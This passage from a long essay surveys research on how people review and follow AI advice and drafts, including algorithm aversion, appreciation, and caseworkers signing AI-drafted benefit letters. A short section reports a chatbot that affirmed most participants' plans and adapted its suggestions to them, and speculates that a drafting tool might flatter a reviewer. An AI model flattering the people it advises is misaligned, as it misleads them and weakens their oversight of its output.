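People who had not yet seen the AI's verdict judged the two sets of cases almost identically, so the differences probably come from the AI. The weight on the AI's verdict is about 0.11 if "low" means 0 and "high" means 100, or about 0.18 if the labels mean something more like 20 and 80. Both figures are well below the average weight of advice, so people can discount an AI's verdict heavily even when they see it before giving their own, at least if they have already read clear evidence.

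Yet a weak influence was enough to cause errors in the confirm-or-modify step. Only 30 percent of those who saw the AI first and 31 percent of those who judged first corrected all three wrong verdicts. About a quarter of the first group and a fifth of the second accepted at least one.

The laboratory results are hard to reconcile with the behavior of officials in Catalonia, who change only 3.2 percent of RisCanvi's ratings. Their agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since many of the ratings may be right. But only 18 percent of the prisoners RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues. The 3.2 percent covers all ratings, so it doesn't show how often officials correct the high ones. Also, the participants in the experiments were members of the public judging a few short cases, whereas the officials use the system in their jobs.

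### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can sometimes put off deciding and ask for more evidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI's answer makes people less willing to do this. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

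The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would err. They used the model Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all of them wrong, whereas newer models often answered most of them correctly. The results therefore show what people do when AI is wrong and they have little to check it against, but don't measure how often AI is wrong.

In the first four experiments, people could choose whether to ask the AI, and most did. In one experiment without money at stake, they asked on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Their confidence was 76 out of 100, but they answered only 10 percent of the questions correctly. People without AI had a confidence of 30 and answered 28 percent correctly.

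The fifth experiment, with 853 people, is the closest to draft review because the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table gives results per 100 questions and counts an answer as wrong if it was neither correct nor withheld.

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
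| No AI, no money at stake | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| AI shown, no money at stake | 7 | 92 | 1 |
| No AI, money at stake | 27 | 34 | 39 |
| AI shown, money at stake | 14 | 79 | 7 |

Without money at stake, showing the AI's answer more than doubled the number of wrong answers. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. But the number of correct answers also fell by 20 per 100, so the AI led some people to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have given a correct one.

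Small payments doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's answer, from 7 to 14 percent, and slightly more people declined to answer. In the experiments where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often. This suggests that people can resist wrong advice more than they usually do, although even with payments they did much worse than people who saw no advice.

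Marcoccia and colleagues describe this as the opposite of egocentric discounting. The contrast may be less sharp, because discounting is weaker when people know little, and most of these participants knew very little about the turtle in *Momo*. People who guess ages can look at the photo, and Agudo's participants had witness statements, but the film questions came with no evidence, so believing a normally reliable AI was not foolish. The experiments also don't show what happens when most of the AI's answers are right, as an agency would expect of its drafts.

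A caseworker has evidence only if she opens the file. Until then, she is in much the same position as the people answering film questions. Without a draft, she might have noticed that she knew too little to decide and asked the claimant why he left his job. The drafted refusal letter gives her an answer before she can notice this.

### How many errors survive in real drafts?

Doctors and nurses provide much of the evidence on real drafts, because many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer records of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City. The professionals used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. Changes to the AI's instructions raised the figure from 12 to 20 percent.

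Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and reports that staff in live trials seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. These trials are strong evidence against the claim that professionals will send whatever the AI wrote. But they don't show that Nevada referees will reject drafts as readily, because disagreeing makes extra work for a referee, while a doctor can usually ignore a draft and type her own reply, which may be shorter.

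Heavy editing doesn't show that physicians catch errors, either. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* gives examples of drafts beside the replies physicians sent. One physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. Another received a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain and sent a 59-word reply. Such edits may make a reply more personal or shorter without correcting anything. The studies in the scoping review commonly measured how much of the text changed and how long the messages were, but neither measure shows whether a wrong statement reached the patient.

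The easiest way to count the errors that survive review is to plant them. Agudo's experiments planted wrong verdicts, and the Los Angeles study planted wrong suggestions to caseworkers, who gave wrong answers about four times in five when they saw one. Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9 percent when an electronic prescribing system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient. People in all three cases were reviewing recommendations, so the results may not apply to reviewing a finished letter.

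One figure for written drafts is more hopeful, although it comes from errors that arose naturally. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Reviewers could not have achieved this reduction of almost nine-tenths by approving notes unread. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

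Two things probably made these errors easier to catch than the one in the refusal letter. When speech recognition fails, it often produces a wrong word, which is visible on the page. *For the record* warns that omissions may be harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Clinicians reviewing notes of their own consultations also remember what the patient told them, so they already have a view of what the note should contain. The caseworker never met the claimant's doctor and can find out what the letter omits only by reading the file.

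## When do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err?

Clinicians who check notes of their own consultations can often see when the software has got something wrong. If a few such mistakes made reviewers stop trusting the drafts, rubber-stamping would partly correct itself. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people react this way. But its participants saw the algorithm's mistakes within seconds and could freely stop using it, and few people who review drafts can do either.

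### Betting on the worse forecaster

In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school's admissions officer. They read details from the applications of real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among their classmates. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and success at work two years later. The researchers had built a statistical model that predicted the rankings from the same information.

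The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups first practiced on 15 students and saw each student's true rank immediately after the forecast. One of these saw only the model's forecasts, another saw only their own, and the third saw both. The control group skipped the practice.

Everyone then forecast ten more students, after first choosing whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. They could earn a dollar each time the forecast that counted was within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile. Participants entered their own forecasts whichever option they chose, so rejecting the model took no extra work.

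The other experiments varied this design. In the airline task, people predicted a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing passengers. They had ten practice forecasts and only one paid forecast.

| Study | People | Task | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students | The original design |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students | Everyone saw both sets of results, under one of three payment rules |
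| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | The model's advantage was much larger |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | A larger repeat of Study 3a |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students | The choice was between the model and another participant |

The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the MBA task and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's results, and they were among the least likely to choose the model even though 610 of them saw it do better than the human.

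*Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from Study 3b, gives the number of people who made each choice:

| Results seen in practice | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57 percent of those who had not seen the model's results chose it, compared with 43 percent of those who had. Seeing the results therefore reduced the share who chose the model by 14 percentage points. "Abandon" is a strong word for this, since more than four in ten people still chose the model after seeing its mistakes. About the same share of those who had not seen its results rejected it.

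### Why the model's errors counted for more

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the algorithm's results lowered their confidence in it. Seeing the human's results significantly lowered their confidence in the human in only one of those studies.

Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model would be within five percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time. The true figure was about 18 percent, based on the average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 from choosing the model. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28 percent, which was much closer but still too high. This fits a suggestion in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) that aversion may come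 from inflated initial expectations.

But people also overrated themselves. Those who saw both sets of results guessed that their own forecasts would be close enough 32 percent of the time, but the true figure for human forecasts was about 14 percent. They guessed 37 percent for the model, so on average they still thought it slightly better. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model's results. They had learned that the model forecast poorly, but they didn't give enough weight to how much worse the human forecasts were.

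A later explanation is that people will accept worse average accuracy for a better chance of a near-perfect forecast. In experiments described by Chicago Booth, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 than about the difference between forecasts off by 10 and 12. Participants were also more likely to rely on their own forecasts when the outcome was harder to predict. But this can't fully explain the earlier results, because participants in Study 3b thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, even after seeing it err.

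Egocentric discounting, the preference for one's own judgment, probably explains some of the resistance to the model, since people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Tse et al. (2024) report the objection that algorithm aversion may simply be a general preference of this kind. But a constant preference would affect all four groups equally, so it would not explain why the model lost support among people who had seen its results. In Study 4, the model also lost support when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

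### How well has the finding held up?

Some of the evidence in the original paper is weak. In Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3a, the choices of people who had seen the model win did not differ significantly from those of people who had not seen its results (p = .111). A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The researchers repeated the procedure in Study 3b with more than twice as many people, because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results. This time the same comparison showed a clear effect (p = .002).

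Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021 and found an effect of similar size. Theirs is the only published replication of the original paper, according to the teaching page *Replication report resources*. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) supports the finding with a different design. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, and their reliance differed only when the advisers were familiar and had erred.

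Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed people through a series of forecasts to see how they responded to bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with only 87 participants they could easily have missed a modest effect. Recovery of trust matters for draft review because a caseworker who loses trust in the system on Monday may regain it by Friday, and an experiment that records only a single choice straight after practice would miss this.

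The all-or-nothing choice may also exaggerate people's resistance. *Not So Averse After All* uses a different measure because the usual method requires people to give up their own forecast entirely. Someone who refuses might still be willing to move halfway towards the model's forecast.

### Does being able to edit make people more accepting?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can change its forecasts. In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose to use them, compared with 76 percent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

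A second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could change each forecast:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Letting people change a forecast by two percentiles worked almost as well as letting them change it by ten, although a two-percentile change can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that adjustments give people a sense of control because they feel able to correct the model's errors. This feeling does not seem to depend on how much they can actually correct.

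In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been on average, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80 percent of each group chose to use the model in some form, and most of them combined it with their own judgment. But in the first round, people who could change the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to accept them unchanged.

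In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also concluded that control made people more tolerant of the model's errors. They left this out of the final version because people had been introduced to other methods since their earlier ratings, so the researchers could not tell whether this or the feedback had changed the ratings.

Later studies also found that control over the output can reduce aversion, though not always as reliably. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* and found that aversion fell significantly when people could change the result. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had trouble reproducing the original finding and confirmed it only in part. They also tested control over how the model was built,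 and found that letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion but letting them change the inputs did not.

Being able to adjust a forecast makes people more willing to accept it, whether it comes from a model or a person. In a further study with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's. Allowing small changes raised the share who accepted the model's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who accepted the person's from 21 to 41 percent.

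A caseworker reviewing a draft letter has this kind of control, because she can usually change the wording before she signs. The experiments suggest that this could make her more willing to accept the draft, which saves time if the letter is correct. But if it leaves out the doctor's note, she might soften the opening, shorten a paragraph and feel that the decision is now her own, while the claimant is still wrongly refused. I am extrapolating here, because participants in the first two studies decided whether to use the model before they saw its forecasts, and they were changing numbers rather than wording.

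The first study also included a group whose situation was closer to draft review. They saw the model's forecast beside each student's details and could enter any number they liked. On average, their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's. People who forecast without seeing the model's answer were 18.7 percentiles away. If everyone who saw the forecast moved the same share, w, of the way towards it, then

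8.2 = (1 − w) × 18.7

and w is about 0.56. This is well above the average weight of 0.39 that people give to advice, although the two figures come from different kinds of experiment. Following the model was sensible here, because it was more accurate than the participants.

Fewer than a third of the people who had to either accept or reject this model outright agreed to use it. But when others who had read the same warning about its errors saw its forecasts, they moved their own more than halfway towards them. Refusing to commit to an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that people will resist its output once they see it.

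### What abandonment requires

In the 2015 experiments, people saw the true outcome of each case soon afterwards and were free to stop using the model. People who review AI drafts often don't see the outcome of each case, see outcomes late when they do, and aren't free to stop using the model.

The caseworker who signs the refusal without noticing the doctor's note may never learn that the draft was wrong if the claimant gives up. If he appeals and wins, the result may go to someone else in the agency. She is even less likely to hear about claims she wrongly approved, because a claimant who receives money he isn't owed has little reason to complain. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see.

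A caseworker could also discover errors by checking the drafts, but then her distrust depends on how much she checks. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 100 drafts, ten of them wrong. One reads the files and catches seven errors. The other signs everything unread, sees no errors and may conclude that the system is excellent. Algorithm aversion would then make the already careful reviewer warier without reducing the rubber-stamper's trust.

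People can read a wrong answer without noticing the error. If the Los Angeles caseworkers had recognised their chatbots' wrong suggestions, those with the least accurate chatbots should have rated them lowest, but the ratings were barely related to accuracy.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than an agency would tolerate. The MBA model had a success rate of 18 percent, so it would miss the five-percentile target in about 12 of 15 practice cases, whereas a system that is right nine times in ten would make one or two errors in 15 drafts. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more when the predictions are nearly perfect, so reviewers might be less likely to abandon a system that drafts well after seeing it err, even if they learned the outcome of every case.

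Participants in the experiments saw 10 or 15 results in a few minutes and chose straight afterwards, whereas an appeal might take months, by which time the caseworker has signed hundreds of other letters. The overturned decision also carries her signature, so she may not know whether to blame the draft or her own review. The feedback in the experiments showed the model's error separately from the person's.

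Referees at Nevada's employment agency are less free to drop their tool than the participants in the experiments were, because the agency chose it for them. A referee can still reject a particular ruling, but that takes extra work, whereas rejecting the model took the participants none. Doctors who receive drafted replies to patients are more like the participants, because they can ignore the drafts and often know the patient well enough to spot a mistake immediately. Algorithm aversion could help explain why the health professionals in New York used so few of their drafts, but they may have had other reasons, such as the drafts' length or tone.

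Reviewers who lose trust in a system but have to keep using it might check its drafts more carefully, or they might needlessly change correct ones. People often reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identifying aircraft with an algorithm's help did so about 45 percent of the time. The 2015 experiments can't show which response to lost trust is more likely, because people who dropped the model rejected its good and bad forecasts together, without having to tell them apart.

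### Visible mistakes by language models

There is little direct evidence on how people react when they see a language model make a mistake. In the closest recent experiment, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some participants read that human economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. Antoniou found no systematic preference for the answers attributed to humans, and notes that early studies consistently found algorithm aversion but later ones have had mixed or null results. The experiment tested how people respond to the label "AI", so it doesn't show what they do after learning that a chatbot was wrong.

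People might forgive a language model more easily than the models in the earlier experiments. Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. A chatbot can produce a better answer when someone points out an error, which may look like learning even if the same fault returns in the next case. In *Watch Me Improve*, showing that an adviser could learn counteracted the effect of familiarity. An announcement like the Nevada agency's that it has fixed its tool's early faults could restore the referees' trust even if other faults remain.

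Some mistakes by language models might also damage trust more than a poor forecast does. People expect forecasts to miss by some amount, but a referee who finds a ruling based on the wrong law may wonder whether the tool understood the case at all. An omission like the missing doctor's note would probably do less damage, because fewer reviewers would notice it.

A direct test would give reviewers a series of drafted letters, reveal the correct decision after each one, and then let them choose whether to keep receiving drafts. A second group would have to keep using the system, and some of their later drafts would contain planted errors. If seeing earlier mistakes makes reviewers more careful, this group should catch more of the planted errors without changing more of the correct letters.

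## Does disliking AI advice make people follow it less?

Reviewers who stop trusting a drafting tool may have to keep using it, and their dislike protects claimants only if it changes what they sign. A caseworker might say in a staff survey that she would rather check a colleague's drafts than the AI's, yet shift her own judgement just as far towards the AI's drafts as towards the colleague's. Studies therefore need to measure what people say they prefer separately from how much their answers change.

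Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that participants gave advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

People who show algorithm appreciation give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, but they can still give it too little. Suppose two caseworkers each put a weekly benefit at $150 and then see a figure of $160. One believes software produced it and settles on $154, a weight of 0.4. The other believes a colleague produced it and settles on $153, a weight of 0.3. The higher weight for software is algorithm appreciation, but if the source is as good as the caseworkers are, both have given it too little weight.

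Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation can both be true because the experiments asked people to do different things. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they could move part of the way towards its answer. In the 2015 aversion experiments, people had to accept or reject the model outright, often after seeing its errors. A caseworker who trusted software more than her colleagues, but trusted herself most, would give more weight to advice labelled "algorithm" than to a colleague's and still refuse to let the algorithm decide her next ten cases.

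### What the meta-analyses found

Two large meta-analyses on when people favour AI appeared in 2025. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes the first, which covers 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants. Under its theory, people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the decision doesn't seem to require personal treatment.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the analysis that splits the decisions at the median on each of these two ratings. The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means people favoured the AI. The last column shows the range in which about 80 percent of comparable results should fall.

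| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

On average, people favoured AI in only one of the four combinations, which fits the theory. The pattern held when the researchers removed eight outliers. But the ranges are wide and all include zero, so an agency could not predict with much confidence whether its staff will favour an AI from how capable the AI seems and how personal the decision seems.

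The researchers also compared studies of behaviour with studies of attitudes. According to MIT Sloan, people were more likely to favour AI in the studies of attitudes. This suggests that people's behaviour is less favourable to AI than their opinions, which counts against the view that people complain about AI and then follow it anyway.

However, "behaviour" covers very different actions in the meta-analysis. It includes both betting on a forecaster, where the 2015 experiments found aversion, and revising an estimate after reading advice, where Logg and colleagues found appreciation. An average across both can't show how much people change their judgements after reading advice, which is what matters for a draft. The comparison is also between studies, which may have differed in their tasks as well as in what they measured.

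Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of consumer experiments. They found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

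The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may exaggerate how much people resist AI in daily life. It has also shrunk over time, especially in what Zehnle and colleagues call cognitive responses, such as judgments of how competent an AI is. In the most recent years it was close to zero. *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary of the research from the business school Esade, also describes people's judgments of AI's usefulness as almost neutral.

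These trends concern what people think of AI more than what they do with its advice. The average of −0.21 combines different kinds of response and is not a weight of advice, so it does not mean that people shift their judgments 21 percent less in response to AI advice.

The two meta-analyses also have conflicting results on robots. People in the studies that MIT Sloan describes were more favourable to AI with a physical form, such as a service robot in a restaurant, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. This matters little for software that drafts letters, but it shows how much such averages depend on which studies the researchers include. Zehnle and colleagues' more relevant finding is that people responded worse to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management, where AI improves productivity. A benefits agency may buy a drafting tool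 to save time, but its decisions affect whether people can pay their rent, so it isn't clear which of these domains the agency resembles more.

### Does casework need personal treatment?

MIT Sloan gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions require someone to understand their circumstances. In casework, the claimant is in the patient's position and may strongly want a person to decide his claim. But the caseworker is the one who reviews the AI draft, and she doesn't need it to understand her own circumstances.

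She may still think that deciding whether a man had a good reason to leave his job requires more individual attention than calculating a weekly benefit from a wage record. If the theory holds for reviewers, she should accept the AI's arithmetic readily and be warier of its judgments about people. That would help the claimant with the doctor's note, whose case depends on his circumstances.

But she has to recognise that his case needs individual attention before she becomes wary of the draft. She may not, because the omission that makes the draft wrong also makes the case look routine.

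Another meta-analysis suggests that people are more averse to AI when they have to act on its advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a strong preference for human advice among people who must decide whether to follow it, which fades among people who only evaluate the advice. For example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan when a human recommends it, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

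The same analysis found that people were more receptive to AI when the stakes were low or the decision felt distant from them. A caseworker has to sign the letter, but someone else lives with the result, and a stranger's claim may feel distant by the end of a long day. Findings about people choosing their own health plans could therefore overstate how much a caseworker will resist AI advice.

### Investors who preferred a person

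Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, two psychologists in Britain, measured both which adviser people preferred and how far the same people followed the advice they got. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on their paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then studied ways to invest money, made a provisional decision, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount they invested. They could win or lose real money.

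In all three experiments, people took AI advice into account about as much as human advice. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more eager to have a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by AI advice when they received it.

A group that prefers human advisers can still, on average, move equally far towards human and AI advice. The average alone doesn't show whether the people who disliked AI most were resisting its advice while others followed it eagerly. The separate finding about trust suggests that they were not, and that an agency could not identify its most resistant reviewers by asking who trusts AI least.

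Earlier reports of the research complicate the result. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports two experiments with 716 people, which may be two of the three in the later paper. A poster of the same name by Musso and Kappes describes games of 32 and 26 investment rounds. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human). The average was 56.78, only a slight preference for a human. The mean weight of advice was 0.43, close to the average in the wider literature.

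But people who strongly preferred either humans or AI took more advice from the adviser they preferred. The poster concludes that preferences barely matter overall, which is understandable because the average participant was nearly indifferent. In an office where many staff oppose a drafting tool, their views might matter more. People's stated intention to take the advice was also a better predictor of their behavior than their preference between advisers.

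Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found a larger gap between preference and behaviour in three experiments with 1,176 people, who again had money at stake. Most participants chose a financial professional over ChatGPT when they could choose freely. But people who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often, and were more satisfied with them, than people who received the professional's.

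Merkle's participants read recommendations that actually came from the two sources, so the AI's may have been better or clearer, whereas the researchers in Logg's experiments could attribute the effect to the label. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its actual recommendations. Merkle's comparison may be more useful for draft review, because a caseworker also sees what the AI produced. She might expect a machine to write poor letters and change her mind when she reads a fluent one, although its fluency isn't evidence about page 14.

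Seeing interim investment results made people appreciate the AI less. Merkle explains that the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. Investors can lose money on good advice, just as an appeal tribunal can overturn a reasonable decision when new evidence appears.

None of these experiments shows that following the AI was a mistake. Musso and Kappes found that people's dislike did little to reduce the AI's influence on them, but did not test whether its advice was profitable or accurate, so that influence could have been good or bad.

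### Trusting the AI more without following it more

Stated trust can also mislead in the opposite direction. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they had. The final sample of 572 people included those who acted as advisers.

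| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.4 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's actions | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average amount suggested, if any | £37 | £36 | – |
| Average donation | £26 | £28 | £30 |

People rated the AI as much more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and as more rational and convincing, yet the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for no difference was about five to one when comparing AI with human advice, but only a little over two to one when comparing AI advice with none, so the AI may still have had a modest effect on donations.

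The advisers gave people little reason to behave differently, so these results don't show that people ignore an adviser they trust. The AI and the humans suggested nearly the same amount when they named one, and the AI agreed with most people's plans. Someone who intends to give £20 and is told that £20 is a fine choice has no reason to change the amount, however much they trust the adviser.

The AI seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its average suggestion was well under half of that. The experiment would have been a much better test of whether trust makes people follow advice if the AI had pressed everyone to give the full amount.

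A draft letter can't adapt to its reviewer in this way if the software writes it before she has expressed a view. The draft may differ from what she would have decided, and we can see whether she follows it only when it does. But if she can discuss the draft with the system, its replies might be just as agreeable. She could describe the claim as a simple voluntary departure, be told that her reading is sound, and trust the tool more as a result.

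Participants reported that the AI had changed their minds slightly more than the human had, although their donations showed no clear difference. Such self-reports may therefore be unreliable, including a reviewer's account of how much a draft influenced her.

### Rejecting advice and losing confidence

AI advice may affect even people who reject it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld ran with 440 people and published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each participant had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. The participant then predicted how much the other player had given in return, and rated their confidence in that prediction. After seeing an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, the participant could revise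 the prediction and then rated their confidence again.

The researchers always set the estimate above or below the person's own prediction. People became less confident after seeing it, and those who rejected it lost more confidence than those who didn't. A person could therefore have a weight of advice of 0 and still end up less sure of the answer. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to a person's own estimate raises confidence.

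The result is less certain for two reasons. No one answered twice without seeing advice, so some of the decline in confidence might have come from thinking about the question again. The people who rejected the advice may also have started out more confident, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time because of regression to the mean. This could make their confidence appear to fall the most.

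If the effect is real, its consequences for draft review depend on what happens after the rejection. A Nevada referee who rightly rejected a draft but became less confident might back down when the agency investigates the discrepancy, or might sign the next doubtful draft to avoid another investigation. The experiment measured neither response, and lower confidence would be an improvement if the referee had been wrong to reject the draft.

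Confidence also helped explain who followed the advice. Among people whose confidence generally matched their accuracy, 48 percent of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work suggesting that reliance on AI may depend more on people's confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI. So a caseworker who distrusts the tool but doubts her grasp of the rules may follow it more than a colleague who likes it and knows the rules well.

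### General dislike and specific doubts

Distrust sometimes makes people follow advice less, as it did when Jaquiery warned participants about one adviser. The warning gave them a specific reason to doubt that adviser, whereas Musso and Kappes asked about AI in general. Someone can dislike AI because of its effect on jobs or the environment and still see nothing wrong with a particular recommendation.

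Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* how people come to doubt a particular chatbot. Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. Each participant's chatbot was either always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent of the time.

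Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent. Participants did not learn to discount the unreliable chatbot, even though it had argued against answers they had earlier given correctly and with confidence. Distrust based on known errors therefore greatly reduced reliance, but people did not develop it without being told which answers were correct. Most caseworkers rarely get such prompt feedback on the letters they sign.

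General attitudes do sometimes matter, though. In the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, people who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its mistakes, and that task was closer to draft review than an investment game is. Attitudes may matter more when correcting the AI takes effort, since a sceptic has more reason to make that effort. The result is some reason to expect sceptical staff to catch more errors, but Musso and Kappes's finding on trust is a reason not to rely on that.

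Stated distrust therefore poorly predicts whether a reviewer will resist a draft. An agency would learn more by asking reviewers which faults they expect in the drafts and how they would check for them, and more still by planting errors and comparing what reviewers catch with what they said. The investors in Musso and Kappes's experiments also had a provisional decision to return to if they disliked the advice, whereas a caseworker who starts with the draft may not.

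## Do reviewers follow recommendations selectively, and against whom?

Suppose two men claim unemployment benefits in the same week. Both left their jobs on medical advice, and both files contain a doctor's note on page 14, but the AI wrongly refuses both claims in almost identical letters. The caseworker is surprised that the first man would walk out of a job, so she opens his file and finds the note. The second man belongs to a group she considers unreliable, so the letter seems plausible and she signs it. She has caught half of the errors, but her checking helps only claimants she doesn't already distrust.

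This is selective adherence. It would not show up in her average trust in the drafts or in her views on AI. The best-known test is a set of three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022).

### Choosing which teacher to let go

In Study 1, 605 people chose which of three teachers a school should let go. One teacher had a low score, which the researchers described as 95 percent accurate, but a written evaluation contradicted it. Some participants read that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Only 11.5 percent followed the algorithm's score, and 11.9 percent followed the expert's. People choosing at random would have let the low-scored teacher go a third of the time, so most participants gave more weight to the written evaluation.

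Study 2 repeated the experiment with 904 people and varied the low-scored teacher's name, which was either Dutch or Moroccan-Dutch. The table shows how often participants let her go:

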